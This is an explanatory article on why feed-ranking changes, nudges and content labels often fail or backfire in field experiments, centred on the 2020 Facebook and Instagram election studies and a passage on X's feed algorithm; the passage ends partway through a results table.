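# Why well-intentioned changes to feeds, nudges and content labels fail or backfire in field experiments

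## What are these interventions, and what counts as a backfire?

Ranking interventions, nudges and content labels influence what people see or do without forbidding anything. A ranking intervention changes which items a feed or search page shows and in what order. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. A content label is a notice on an item or page, such as a warning, a fact-check or a source rating. Social media companies, governments and academic researchers have used these interventions against political hostility, false claims, unpaid taxes and wasted water. They have tested many of them in field experiments, which randomly assign people to conditions as they go about their ordinary activities. Many changes had no measurable effect, and some made matters worse. Writers on the subject tend to call all of these failures "backfires", though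 the word fits only some of them.

### How a feed ranks posts

When a user opens the main feed on X, formerly Twitter, software assembles it in four stages, which *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced through the company's published code. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would react to each post, and a formula turns the predictions into a score. Filters, some of which run before the scoring, remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. Finally, the software mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and suggested accounts.

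Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. They describe the core of a ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of such predictions, to which a platform may add hundreds of further terms. A simple version looks like this:

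score = (w₁ × chance of a like) + (w₂ × chance of a comment) + (w₃ × chance of a share) + (w₄ × expected minutes of viewing)

The models estimate the chances and the minutes from records of past behaviour. People at the company choose the weights, w₁ to w₄. Suppose they choose 1 for a like, 2 for a comment, 2 for a share and 0.2 for each minute. The cooking video in the invented example below then scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.52 and ranks first.

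| Post | Chance of like | Chance of comment | Chance of share | Minutes | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Political argument | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Raising the comment weight from 2 to 10 reverses the order of these three posts. The political argument moves from last to first, even though the posts and the predictions about the user haven't changed. A team that raised the weight hoping for more conversation between friends would get an argument at the top of the feed.

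Companies also change real weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, which says Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula in 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply counts 5. Social Media Today reported that the same 2026 list gives about 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting the post. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a report therefore takes 0.234 off the score, nearly half of what a like that was certain to happen would add.

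Companies rank posts by engagement because they can measure it for every post. A company may want users who are satisfied and still there in a year, but it has no good way to connect that goal to choosing which post to show one person at one moment, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. Engagement is therefore a proxy measure, a quantity that a company optimises because the outcome it cares about is hard to measure.

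Order matters because people react most to what they see first. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that users liked and reposted posts near the top at markedly higher rates. Some of that gap may exist because the feed put the more interesting papers first. It is harder to predict how much a given change in score will alter a post's reach. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their reach could have grown by more or less than that, because each reaction to a post affects its later spread. In a toy simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's guide to recommendation algorithms, cutting the chance that users saw a post by 10% barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. Engineers cannot work out the effect of a new weight from the formula,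 so they test it on live users.

### An example of each intervention

YouTube once lowered the ranking scores of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. This was a ranking intervention, since the videos stayed on the site but fewer people saw them. An employer that starts enrolling new staff in its pension scheme by default, instead of requiring them to opt in, is using a nudge, because the scheme and its cost are unchanged and anyone may still opt out. One example of a content label is a line under a post stating that fact-checkers rated its claim false.

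Platforms often combine these interventions. Facebook has used outside fact-checkers' verdicts both to rank posts lower and to label them, so a comparison of how far labelled and unlabelled posts spread there would measure the combined effect of the label and the lower ranking.

### Why researchers assign people at random

Surveys find that people with polarized attitudes report consuming more news from sources that share their politics (like-minded news). As Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, people with extreme views also seek out such news. Surveys would therefore find the same pattern even if the news had no effect on people's attitudes.

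Random assignment deals with this. If a computer randomly chooses who gets the altered feed, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, both in their politics and in traits nobody measured. If a later difference is too large to be chance, the alteration caused it. Platforms constantly run such comparisons, called A/B tests. Cunningham and colleagues say the tests used to make launch decisions usually last one to two weeks, which can be too short. After YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

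### Measuring an effect

Many of the political experiments try to reduce affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points. The gap measures feelings rather than policy disagreement, since people can disagree about policy and still like each other. One undesirable way for the gap to shrink is for people to feel colder toward their own party.

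In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 2,000 volunteers and offer a random 1,000 of them a browser extension that hides insulting political posts. Three months later, the average gap is 50 points in the control group and 48 in the group offered the extension. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcomes between everyone assigned to the intervention and everyone assigned to control, whether or not they complied, so here it is −2 points.

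Only 40% of those with the offer installed the extension, however, and nobody in the control group did. The complier effect is the average effect on people who took up the intervention because of their assignment. To get it, the researchers divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in take-up between the groups:

−2 ÷ (0.40 − 0.00) = −5 points

If 10% of the control group had found the extension on their own, the divisor would be 0.30 and the complier effect would be −6.7 points. The calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, and that nobody did the opposite of what their assignment encouraged.

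Both numbers are correct, but they have different uses. A government deciding whether to offer the extension to the public needs the intention-to-treat effect, because most of the public will ignore the offer too. The complier effect measures what the extension does to people who use it. It is larger, but the evidence for it is no stronger, because the division enlarges the uncertainty by the same factor. For instance, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports an effect of 0.12 points on a seven-point scale for all the Republicans assigned to treatment and 0.60 for the most attentive, with almost the same statistical strength.

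To compare results across different scales, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, which measures how much people differ. If the thermometer gap has an SD of 30 points, roughly two thirds of people lie within 30 points of the average. An effect of −2 points is then −0.07 SD.

Chance still has to be reckoned with. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error that random assignment and sampling leave in the estimate, is

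30 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) = 1.34 points

A 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Intervals built this way contain the true effect 95 times in 100. For the extension, the interval runs from −4.6 to +0.6 points. It includes zero, so this is a null result, meaning that the researchers cannot tell the estimate apart from zero. A null result is informative only about effects outside its interval, and this interval also includes a fall of 4 points, which many people would think worth having.

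Researchers can calculate beforehand the smallest effect a study can reliably detect, which is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the other 0.84 ensures that a true effect of that size meets it in 80% of repetitions. This 80% is the study's power. For the extension, 2.8 standard errors come to 3.8 points, or 0.125 SD. With only 40% take-up, the extension would have to move its actual users by more than 9 points for the study to detect the effect reliably. Ten times as many volunteers would reduce the standard error to 0.42 points and the detectable effect to 1.2, and the same estimate of −2 would then be clearly different from zero. Asking people the same questions before the experiment also helps, because researchers can then subtract much of the ordinary variation between them.

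The interpretation of most results in this field depends on these margins. The specialists at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop concluded that ranking changes can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift attitudes enough for a typical experiment to detect. With over 23,000 participants, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. A study with a few hundred people could not have ruled out effects nearly that small.

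### Four outcomes that go by the name of backfire

Researchers at Queen Mary University of London and elsewhere sorted the failed behavioural interventions described in 65 articles, published between 2008 and 2019, into eight types of failure. They classify an intervention as a backfire if it makes the problem worse, according to the university's *Nudges fail more often than is reported, experts warn*. Because they chose articles that reported failures, the count cannot show how often interventions fail. *The dark side of streaking*, a paper on recreational runners who try to run every day, uses "backfire" more loosely, for any unintended negative consequence.

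**The intervention never reached people.** They did not install the extension, or they scrolled past the label. Cunningham and colleagues report that users often don't use the settings that let them adjust their own feeds. An experiment on such a setting may show no average effect and reveal very little about what the setting does for someone who turns it on.

**The intervention changed what people saw, but not the outcome.** In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, the share of like-minded content fell from over half of what people saw to about 36%, but none of eight measures of attitude changed detectably. The assumption that less like-minded content would mean less polarization failed.

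**The outcome moved the wrong way.** In its summary of the same research, The Communication Initiative gives the example of dieters who read a message about the drawbacks of certain unhealthy foods and can end up wanting and eating more of them. Similarly, the Republicans in Bail and colleagues' experiment became more conservative after following a liberal account. Only this kind of result is a reverse effect in the strict sense, because the targeted outcome changed in the direction opposite to the one intended.

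**The target improved while something else got worse.** The Communication Initiative gives the example of a campaign that lowers residents' water consumption but raises their electricity use. This side effect may cancel the benefit, even though the campaign achieved its goal.

To tell a reverse effect from a side effect, we need to know what a change was meant to do, and companies don't always make that clear. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its ranking formula around what it called meaningful social interactions, with the stated goal of showing more from friends and family and less from media and brands. The new formula counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and the following year the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's guide calls this the opposite of the intended effect,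 but relative to the stated goal it was a side effect. The evidence comes from leaked documents and an interpretation of the formula's weights, not from a published experiment.

A reverse effect also has to meet the same standard of statistical significance as a benefit. Democrats in Bail and colleagues' study moved 0.02 points to the left, away from the conservative account they followed, a shift so small that chance easily explains it. When a study tests twenty outcomes of an intervention that has no effect, about one will look statistically significant on average, and that result is as likely to point in the wrong direction as the right one.

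## What happened when Facebook and Instagram feeds were changed during the 2020 US election?

During the 2020 US presidential election campaign, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a set of field experiments with outside academics. Six tested remedies that critics of social media had called for or that followed from their complaints. The researchers either showed people posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, removed sources that repeatedly post falsehoods, removed political advertisements, or paid people to leave the platform for six weeks. Most of these changes greatly altered what people saw. None detectably reduced political polarization, and two left participants knowing less about the news.

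### How Meta and the academics ran the experiments

The experiments were part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks*, Meta worked with 17 academics, who agreed to take part only if they could publish whatever they found without interference. The academics who led each paper had final say over its analysis plan and text. Meta covered the costs but did not pay them for the work, and several disclosed other financial ties to the company.

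Meta still controlled the data and the tools. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that 12 of the latest paper's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and that all its measurements come from Meta's own systems. The project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against making it the model for future research.

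Meta recruited volunteers by placing survey invitations in their feeds between 31 August and 12 September 2020. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users to the feed experiments. Of these, 988,247 clicked on the invitation, 193,880 (about 1.3% of those invited) consented to take part, and 75,276 completed the baseline survey. Participants knew that the researchers might change parts of what they saw, but not which parts.

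The volunteers were not typical users. In Nyhan and colleagues' sample, 54% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 51% had a college degree. They also used Facebook more than most people and saw more content from like-minded sources. The researchers corrected for this by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Weighting can correct for traits the researchers measured, such as education, but not for whatever else makes someone willing to join a study.

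The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a control group with unchanged feeds or to one of several groups with altered feeds. The changes lasted from 24 September to 23 December 2020, from about six weeks before the election to seven weeks after it. Participants could answer five surveys: two before the changes began, one in October, one from 4 to 18 November and one from 9 to 23 December. The researchers measured attitudes in the last two, while the feeds were still altered. Under a stopping rule borrowed from clinical trials, they would have ended a change early if it had affected participants' welfare much more than expected.

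The researchers preregistered their analyses by filing a plan that named the outcomes and methods before they had the data. This prevents a team from trying many outcomes and reporting only the one that worked. They also adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, which the papers on deactivation and advertising report as a q-value. Among all results with a q-value below 0.05, no more than about 5% are expected to be false alarms. Some estimates below have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero but fail this stricter test.

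### Chronological feeds and feeds without reshares

A common proposal is to replace engagement-based ranking with a feed that shows the newest posts first, so that a post would gain no advantage from provoking an angry reaction. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this proposal in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* by switching a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months.

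Some of the hoped-for changes occurred on Facebook, where people saw less content that Meta's software classed as uncivil or as containing slurs, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But people on both Facebook and Instagram also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. This is probably at least partly because a feed that ignores Facebook's ranking formula also stops demoting posts that fact-checkers have rated false.

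People on chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms and did less while they were there, so the experiment changed how much social media they consumed as well as the order in which they saw it. Guess and colleagues still found no significant change in affective polarization, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. A later experiment on X also found that moving users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views, although Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes a different result for the opposite switch.

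The same team tested a narrower change by removing reshares, which are posts that people pass on to their own friends or followers. Resharing is the main way a post reaches people beyond its author's audience. Facebook had reason to suspect reshares because it had already linked viral posts to misinformation. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports an experiment in which a random group of Facebook users saw no reshared content for three months.

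These users saw less from untrustworthy sources, as intended. They also saw much less political news of every kind, because reshares carry ordinary journalism as well as falsehoods. They clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked on partisan news less often. Their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change, but their knowledge of the news clearly fell. The researchers are confident that knowledge fell among the participants but less sure that it would fall among all Facebook users.

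Removing reshares therefore had a side effect on something that most people would want to protect. A platform that looked only at exposure to untrustworthy sources would have counted the change as a success. That exposure rose on the chronological feed and fell on the feed without reshares, but the researchers detected no effect of either change on people's political attitudes.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

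Many critics blame polarization on echo chambers, in which people hear mostly from others who agree with them. Before trying to break these up, Nyhan and colleagues measured how common they were among the 231 million adults in the United States who used Facebook each month. They used Facebook software that scores each user's politics from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). A Page (a public profile for an organisation or public figure) gets the average score of the people who follow it or share its posts. The researchers counted friends, Pages and groups as liberal if they scored 0.4 or less and as conservative if they scored 0.6 or more.

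By this measure, the median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts made up just 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news made up 6.7%.

The researchers lowered the ranking of all posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, including nonpolitical ones. They included these because a holiday photo from a fellow partisan can still signal which group someone belongs to, and because changing only political posts would have made almost no difference to some people's feeds. They chose the strongest demotion that had not left any users with nearly empty feeds in an earlier test.

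During the experiment, the control group got 53.7% of its content from like-minded sources, and the treatment group got 36.2%. On an average day, 92 of the 255 posts the treatment group saw were like-minded, compared with 143 of 267 for the control group. A technical fault let more like-minded posts into the treatment group's feeds on 2 November and on election day, 3 November.

The intervention, which was meant to break up echo chambers, replaced like-minded posts mostly with posts from sources that leaned neither way. The share from these neutral sources rose by 10.3 percentage points, while the share from cross-cutting sources rose by 7.2 points, from 20.7% to 27.9%. Facebook feeds come mostly from accounts people already follow, and few of those belong to political opponents.

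The change improved the rest of the feed in some ways, though the effects were small in absolute terms. Uncivil content fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. Content from sources that repeatedly post misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%, which is 0.62 fewer posts a day, or roughly four a week.

People's behaviour partly offset the intervention. They saw fewer like-minded posts and so reacted to fewer in total, but they became more likely to react to each one they saw. The rate of commenting on and resharing like-minded posts rose by 0.13 SD, and the rate of clicking and liking rose by 0.04 SD. For cross-cutting posts, both rates fell slightly. Nyhan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people seek out congenial material whatever the algorithm does. Selection may also explain part of it. The like-minded posts that still appeared after a heavy demotion were probably those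 with the highest predicted engagement to begin with.

None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly. They covered affective polarization, extremity of ideology, views on issues, groups and candidates, and beliefs about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero. The eighth, on whether people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD toward more consistency. That would be a small reverse effect if real, but it was not significant after adjustment. Nor were any of the 272 estimates for particular groups, such as the very conservative or the less digitally skilled.

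The study could detect very small effects among its own participants. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, an experiment with 23,377 people split evenly can reliably detect an effect of

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 11,688) = 0.037 SD

Nyhan and colleagues reduced this to 0.019 SD for affective polarization by adjusting for what they knew about participants beforehand, including their earlier survey answers. The limits for Facebook users in general are wider, at 0.12 SD across the eight measures, because weighting adds uncertainty.

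Whether 0.12 SD is small depends on the comparison. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At that rate, 0.12 SD is nearly six years of growth. The experiment shows that cutting like-minded content by a third for three months does not transform people's politics, but it does not rule out effects that would still matter if they lasted or built up over years.

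### Removing sources that repeatedly post falsehoods

A more direct approach to misinformation is to remove the sources that spread it. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues tested this in the same three months in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026). They counted a Page, group, website or Instagram account as untrustworthy if Meta had penalised it at least twice after outside fact-checkers found misinformation in its posts.

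Untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% of what the median Instagram user saw. Exposure was very uneven. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), 23% of Facebook users, or 53 million accounts, received 80% of all exposure to these sources on the platform. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, they made up at least 14% of the feed. Most exposure came from sources that people had chosen to follow, rather than from recommendations or reshares.

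The researchers removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 Facebook and Instagram users who took part. Exposure in the feed fell by about 70% on both platforms. AdNews reports a smaller drop in average daily views, about 54% on each platform. Facebook participants saw 2.6 such posts a day instead of 5.6, and Instagram participants saw 10.6 instead of 22.9. These averages may include views outside the feed, such as when someone visits a Page directly, which the intervention did not affect.

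The researchers measured ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarization and trust in the media. None changed measurably. The result was the same for people who had seen the largest amount of untrustworthy content beforehand, although the estimates for this group are less precise, according to UTS. That is a serious limitation, because an effect would be most plausible in this group.

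The change was tiny for an ordinary participant. On Facebook it removed about 3 of 250 posts a day, so a large shift in political attitudes would have been surprising. Rizoiu adds that the definition of an untrustworthy source covers only those that fact-checkers caught. For Covid vaccines, researchers estimated that misleading posts nobody flagged had 46 times the total impact of the flagged ones. Meta also introduced 63 emergency measures against falsehoods around the election, which made the control group's feeds cleaner than usual for part of the period. Researchers dispute how much this affects the results.

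The finding supports the fairly narrow conclusion that removing known repeat offenders from the feed for three months is unlikely to change beliefs quickly. We can infer little from it about what happens when a platform stops policing such sources. Meta ended outside fact-checking in the United States in 2025, so the penalties that the experiment relied on no longer exist there. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure could increase considerably.

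### Removing political advertisements

Political ads on social media raised a different concern. Campaigns can target them at particular individuals, and critics feared they would use this to mislead voters, discourage them from voting or set them against each other. Twitter refused political ads in 2020, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave the risk to elections as the reason. Over half of Americans said social media companies should not allow political ads at all.

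Allcott and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. On both platforms, one group saw no political advertisements. For another group on Facebook, the experiment removed only the political advertisements that advertisers had targeted using their own data, such as a list of supporters' names. Other advertisements replaced the missing ones, so participants saw as many as before. The researchers had planned to continue into December, but the experiment covered only the six weeks before 4 November, when Meta unexpectedly stopped running political advertisements.

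Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week, and the most exposed 1% saw at least 175. The Instagram average was 6.2. Democratic ads went mostly to Democrats and Republican ads mostly to Republicans, while undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46% were meant to raise money and 26% to persuade.

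The experiment had nine main outcomes, and none of them changed significantly after adjustment. The following limits come from the 95% confidence intervals:

| Outcome | Effects larger than this are ruled out |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, affective polarization, issue polarization, perceived legitimacy of the election, political participation | 0.043 SD |
| Favourability toward Donald Trump | 0.024 SD |
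| Turnout | about 0.7 percentage points |

The paper gives the turnout figure as 0.0069 percentage points, but it should be 0.69 percentage points, because the researchers recorded turnout as 0 for not voting and 1 for voting. No experiment of this size could measure turnout to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

Two results were significant before the adjustment for multiple tests. Removing all political advertisements from Facebook appeared to raise engagement with other political content by 0.02 SD. Removing only the targeted ones appeared to raise support for Trump by 0.027 on a scale from −1 (a Biden vote) to 1 (a Trump vote). The researchers doubt the second result because removing all political advertisements, including the targeted ones, had no such effect. The apparent effect also came mostly from people who would have seen few political advertisements anyway, and opinions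 of Trump did not change. With nine outcomes and three treatment groups, there were 27 tests, and on average one or two would be significant at the usual threshold by chance alone.

The experiment was much less conclusive about whether Facebook advertising is worth a campaign's money than about whether it changes a country's politics. An effect too small to change a country's politics can still be worth paying for. Pooling both parties, Allcott and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 of presidential advertising on Facebook. An earlier study estimated that television advertising gained about 6 votes per $1,000, so Facebook advertisements could work as well as television ones, or several times better, without the experiment detecting it. The researchers also could not rule out that the advertisements raised more in donations than they cost.

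### Leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks

The most drastic test removed the platform altogether. Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to deactivate their accounts for money. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of staying off for the last five weeks. Paying the control group for a short break made the two groups' experiences more alike, which reduced the risk that more people would drop out of one group than the other or that participants would guess what the researchers hoped to find.

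Most people kept to the deal. During those five weeks, about 15% of the deactivation group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers report complier effects, which they calculate from a measure of how far each person cut their use:

reduction = (average use in the control group − own use) ÷ average use in the control group

The measure is 1 for someone who never logged in and 0 for someone who used the platform as much as the average control participant. It averaged about (0.90 − 0.15) ÷ 0.90, or 0.83, across the group, so the intention-to-treat effects are about five sixths of the figures below.

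People who left Facebook spent little of the time they saved on news. The control group used Facebook for 43 minutes a day, while those who left spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social apps, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more on news apps. Those who left also reported getting political information slightly less often from almost every source, including television.

Deactivation had a few effects that passed the adjusted test. It reduced political participation by 0.167 SD for Facebook and 0.090 SD for Instagram. The reduction came mainly from posting about politics and signing petitions online, and people without an account would be expected to post less. Voter turnout did not change significantly, and the results rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points.

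Leaving Facebook also reduced knowledge of recent news by 0.098 SD, a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. Participants were less likely to know, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. This agrees with the experiment on reshares and earlier deactivation studies. People who had left Facebook also trusted political information on it slightly less. After the payments ended, they spent 23% less time on it than the control group up to the end of December, and the equivalent reduction for Instagram was 15%.

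Other estimates pointed in the direction that critics of Facebook would expect, but were not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. People who left Facebook became better at telling true stories from false ones by an estimated 0.042 SD (q = 0.132). They were less likely to believe, for example, that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Using Facebook may therefore increase both knowledge of real news and belief in false news, though the evidence for the first is stronger. Affective polarization fell by an estimated 0.031 SD, with an interval from −0.062 to just below zero (q = 0.189). A drop of that size would reverse about a year and a half of the long-term growth in polarization. The estimate for leaving Instagram was nearly the same, −0.030 SD.

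The estimated effect on voting attracts the most attention because an effect of that size could decide an election. Leaving Facebook lowered net votes for Trump by 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1, with an interval from −0.046 to −0.005 (q = 0.076). Someone who switches from Trump to Biden moves two points on this scale, so the estimate is equivalent to 13 switches per 1,000 participants. But opinions of Trump barely moved, and Allcott and colleagues calculate that such a small change in opinion would normally go with a much smaller change in votes. The result is therefore best treated as a reason to repeat the experiment.

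The most precise null results were for issue polarization and the perceived legitimacy of the election. For both platforms, the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. A smaller experiment before the 2018 midterm elections had found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people encounter a lot of politics during a presidential campaign whether or not they use Facebook, or because the two studies asked about different issues.

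### The six experiments side by side

The table lists effects that passed the researchers' own tests. "None detected" refers to average effects over the period of each experiment.

| Change | Intended effect | Change in exposure | Change in attitudes | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed (Facebook, Instagram) | Less hostility and polarization | Less uncivil content on Facebook; more political content on both platforms | None detected | More content from untrustworthy sources; less time on the platforms |
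| No reshares (Facebook) | Less misinformation and polarization | Less from untrustworthy sources | None detected | Less political news; lower news knowledge among participants |
| Fewer like-minded sources (Facebook) | Less polarization | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% | None detected; effects of 0.12 SD or more ruled out | Higher rate of engagement with the like-minded posts that remained; slightly less uncivil content and misinformation |
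| No untrustworthy sources (Facebook, Instagram) | Fewer false beliefs | Down about 70% in the feed | None detected on ten outcomes | None detected |
| No political advertisements (Facebook, Instagram) | Less manipulation and polarization | From 23 a week to none on Facebook; from 6.2 to none on Instagram | None detected; effects above 0.043 SD on polarization ruled out | None detected |
| Deactivation (Facebook, Instagram) | Less polarization and fewer false beliefs | Daily use down about 83% | No detected change in polarization; less trust in political information from the platform | Less political participation, mainly online; lower news knowledge after leaving Facebook |

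## Do the 2020 null results show that feed algorithms have no political effect?

The researchers who altered people's feeds in 2020 detected no resulting change in political polarization. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, went further in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), writing that the experiments added to research showing little sign that the design of Facebook and Instagram, by itself, makes partisans more hostile or does much to change political views. The journal *Science*, which had published some of the papers, objected to his interpretation. Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who served as the project's independent observer, told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he agreed with the journal.

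An experiment estimates the difference between two feeds for one group of people over one period. Anyone who concludes from the null results that feed algorithms have no political effect is assuming that the results would also hold with a different comparison feed, for new users, over several years, and if everyone's feed changed at once. Critics have questioned each of these assumptions, some with better evidence than others.

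### Facebook changed the comparison feed during the experiment

In the chronological-feed experiment, the control group used the same feed as other Facebook users. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to that feed, which it called "break glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, looked for the effects of these changes using Meta's data on views of news articles from more than a thousand outlets. From election day, 3 November 2020, until early March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than before.

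In one of the experiment's main findings about exposure, Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy sources' share of the feed was 40.9% lower under Facebook's algorithm than in the chronological feed. Part of that difference may have been temporary, so the result may overstate how much the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

The possible size of that part is easy to work out. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the control group's share was 59.1. Suppose the emergency changes cut the control group's share by 24% for the whole experiment. Without them it would have been

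59.1 ÷ (1 − 0.24) = 77.8

The gap would then have been 22.2% instead of 40.9%, so the emergency changes would account for nearly half of the reported gap. The ordinary algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did.

A 24% cut could not explain more than this, and it probably explains less. The experiment began on 24 September, so only 51 of its 91 days fell on or after election day. If the cut applied on those days alone, and people's viewing was otherwise steady, the control group's share without it would have been

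59.1 ÷ (40/91 + 0.76 × 51/91) = 68.3

and the gap would have been 31.7%. Some of the changes may also have improved the chronological feed, because people who see fewer false stories have fewer to pass on to their friends. Any such improvement would have reduced the measures' contribution to the gap.

These limits depend on the accuracy of the 24% figure. Bagchi and colleagues compared different months rather than randomly assigned groups, and they counted links to low-rated news outlets, whereas the experiment counted all posts by repeat offenders. They also note that a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden part of the drop, in which case the emergency changes had an effect larger than 24%.

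Guess and colleagues have replied that the emergency changes limit how far their results generalise but do not invalidate the comparison. The comparison is sound, because the study randomly assigned people to the two feeds and both groups lived through the same weeks. But it estimates the chronological feed's effect relative to the algorithm Facebook was then running, and Bagchi and colleagues are right that this was not the algorithm Facebook runs in an ordinary month. According to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response by critics of the project, none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes, so readers could not allow for the difference. The public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of those changes. The researchers had filed their plans in advance, but platforms have no duty to register changes to their algorithms.

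The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects how to interpret the null result on attitudes. The researchers measured attitudes after the election, when the control group had a feed that Meta had deliberately made calmer. If Facebook's usual ranking makes people more hostile, replacing it with a chronological feed in an ordinary month might have helped more than it did that autumn, though nobody has estimated by how much.

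### Turning an algorithm on and turning it off

Most participants in the 2020 experiments had used Facebook for years before anyone altered their feeds. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) illustrate why this matters with an analogy to the language-learning app Duolingo. If researchers asked long-standing users to give up the app for a week, the users would remain about as fluent as before, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Scientists use the term hysteresis when a system doesn't return to its earlier state after the cause of a change is removed.

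The best test of this idea so far is an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned them to one feed or the other for about seven weeks that summer. X had no part in the study. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and returning for a second survey, which 4,965 completed.

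Before the experiment, 76% of participants (3,759) used the algorithmic feed and 24% (1,206) used the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared people who had to switch feeds with people who kept theirs, so they could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
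| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
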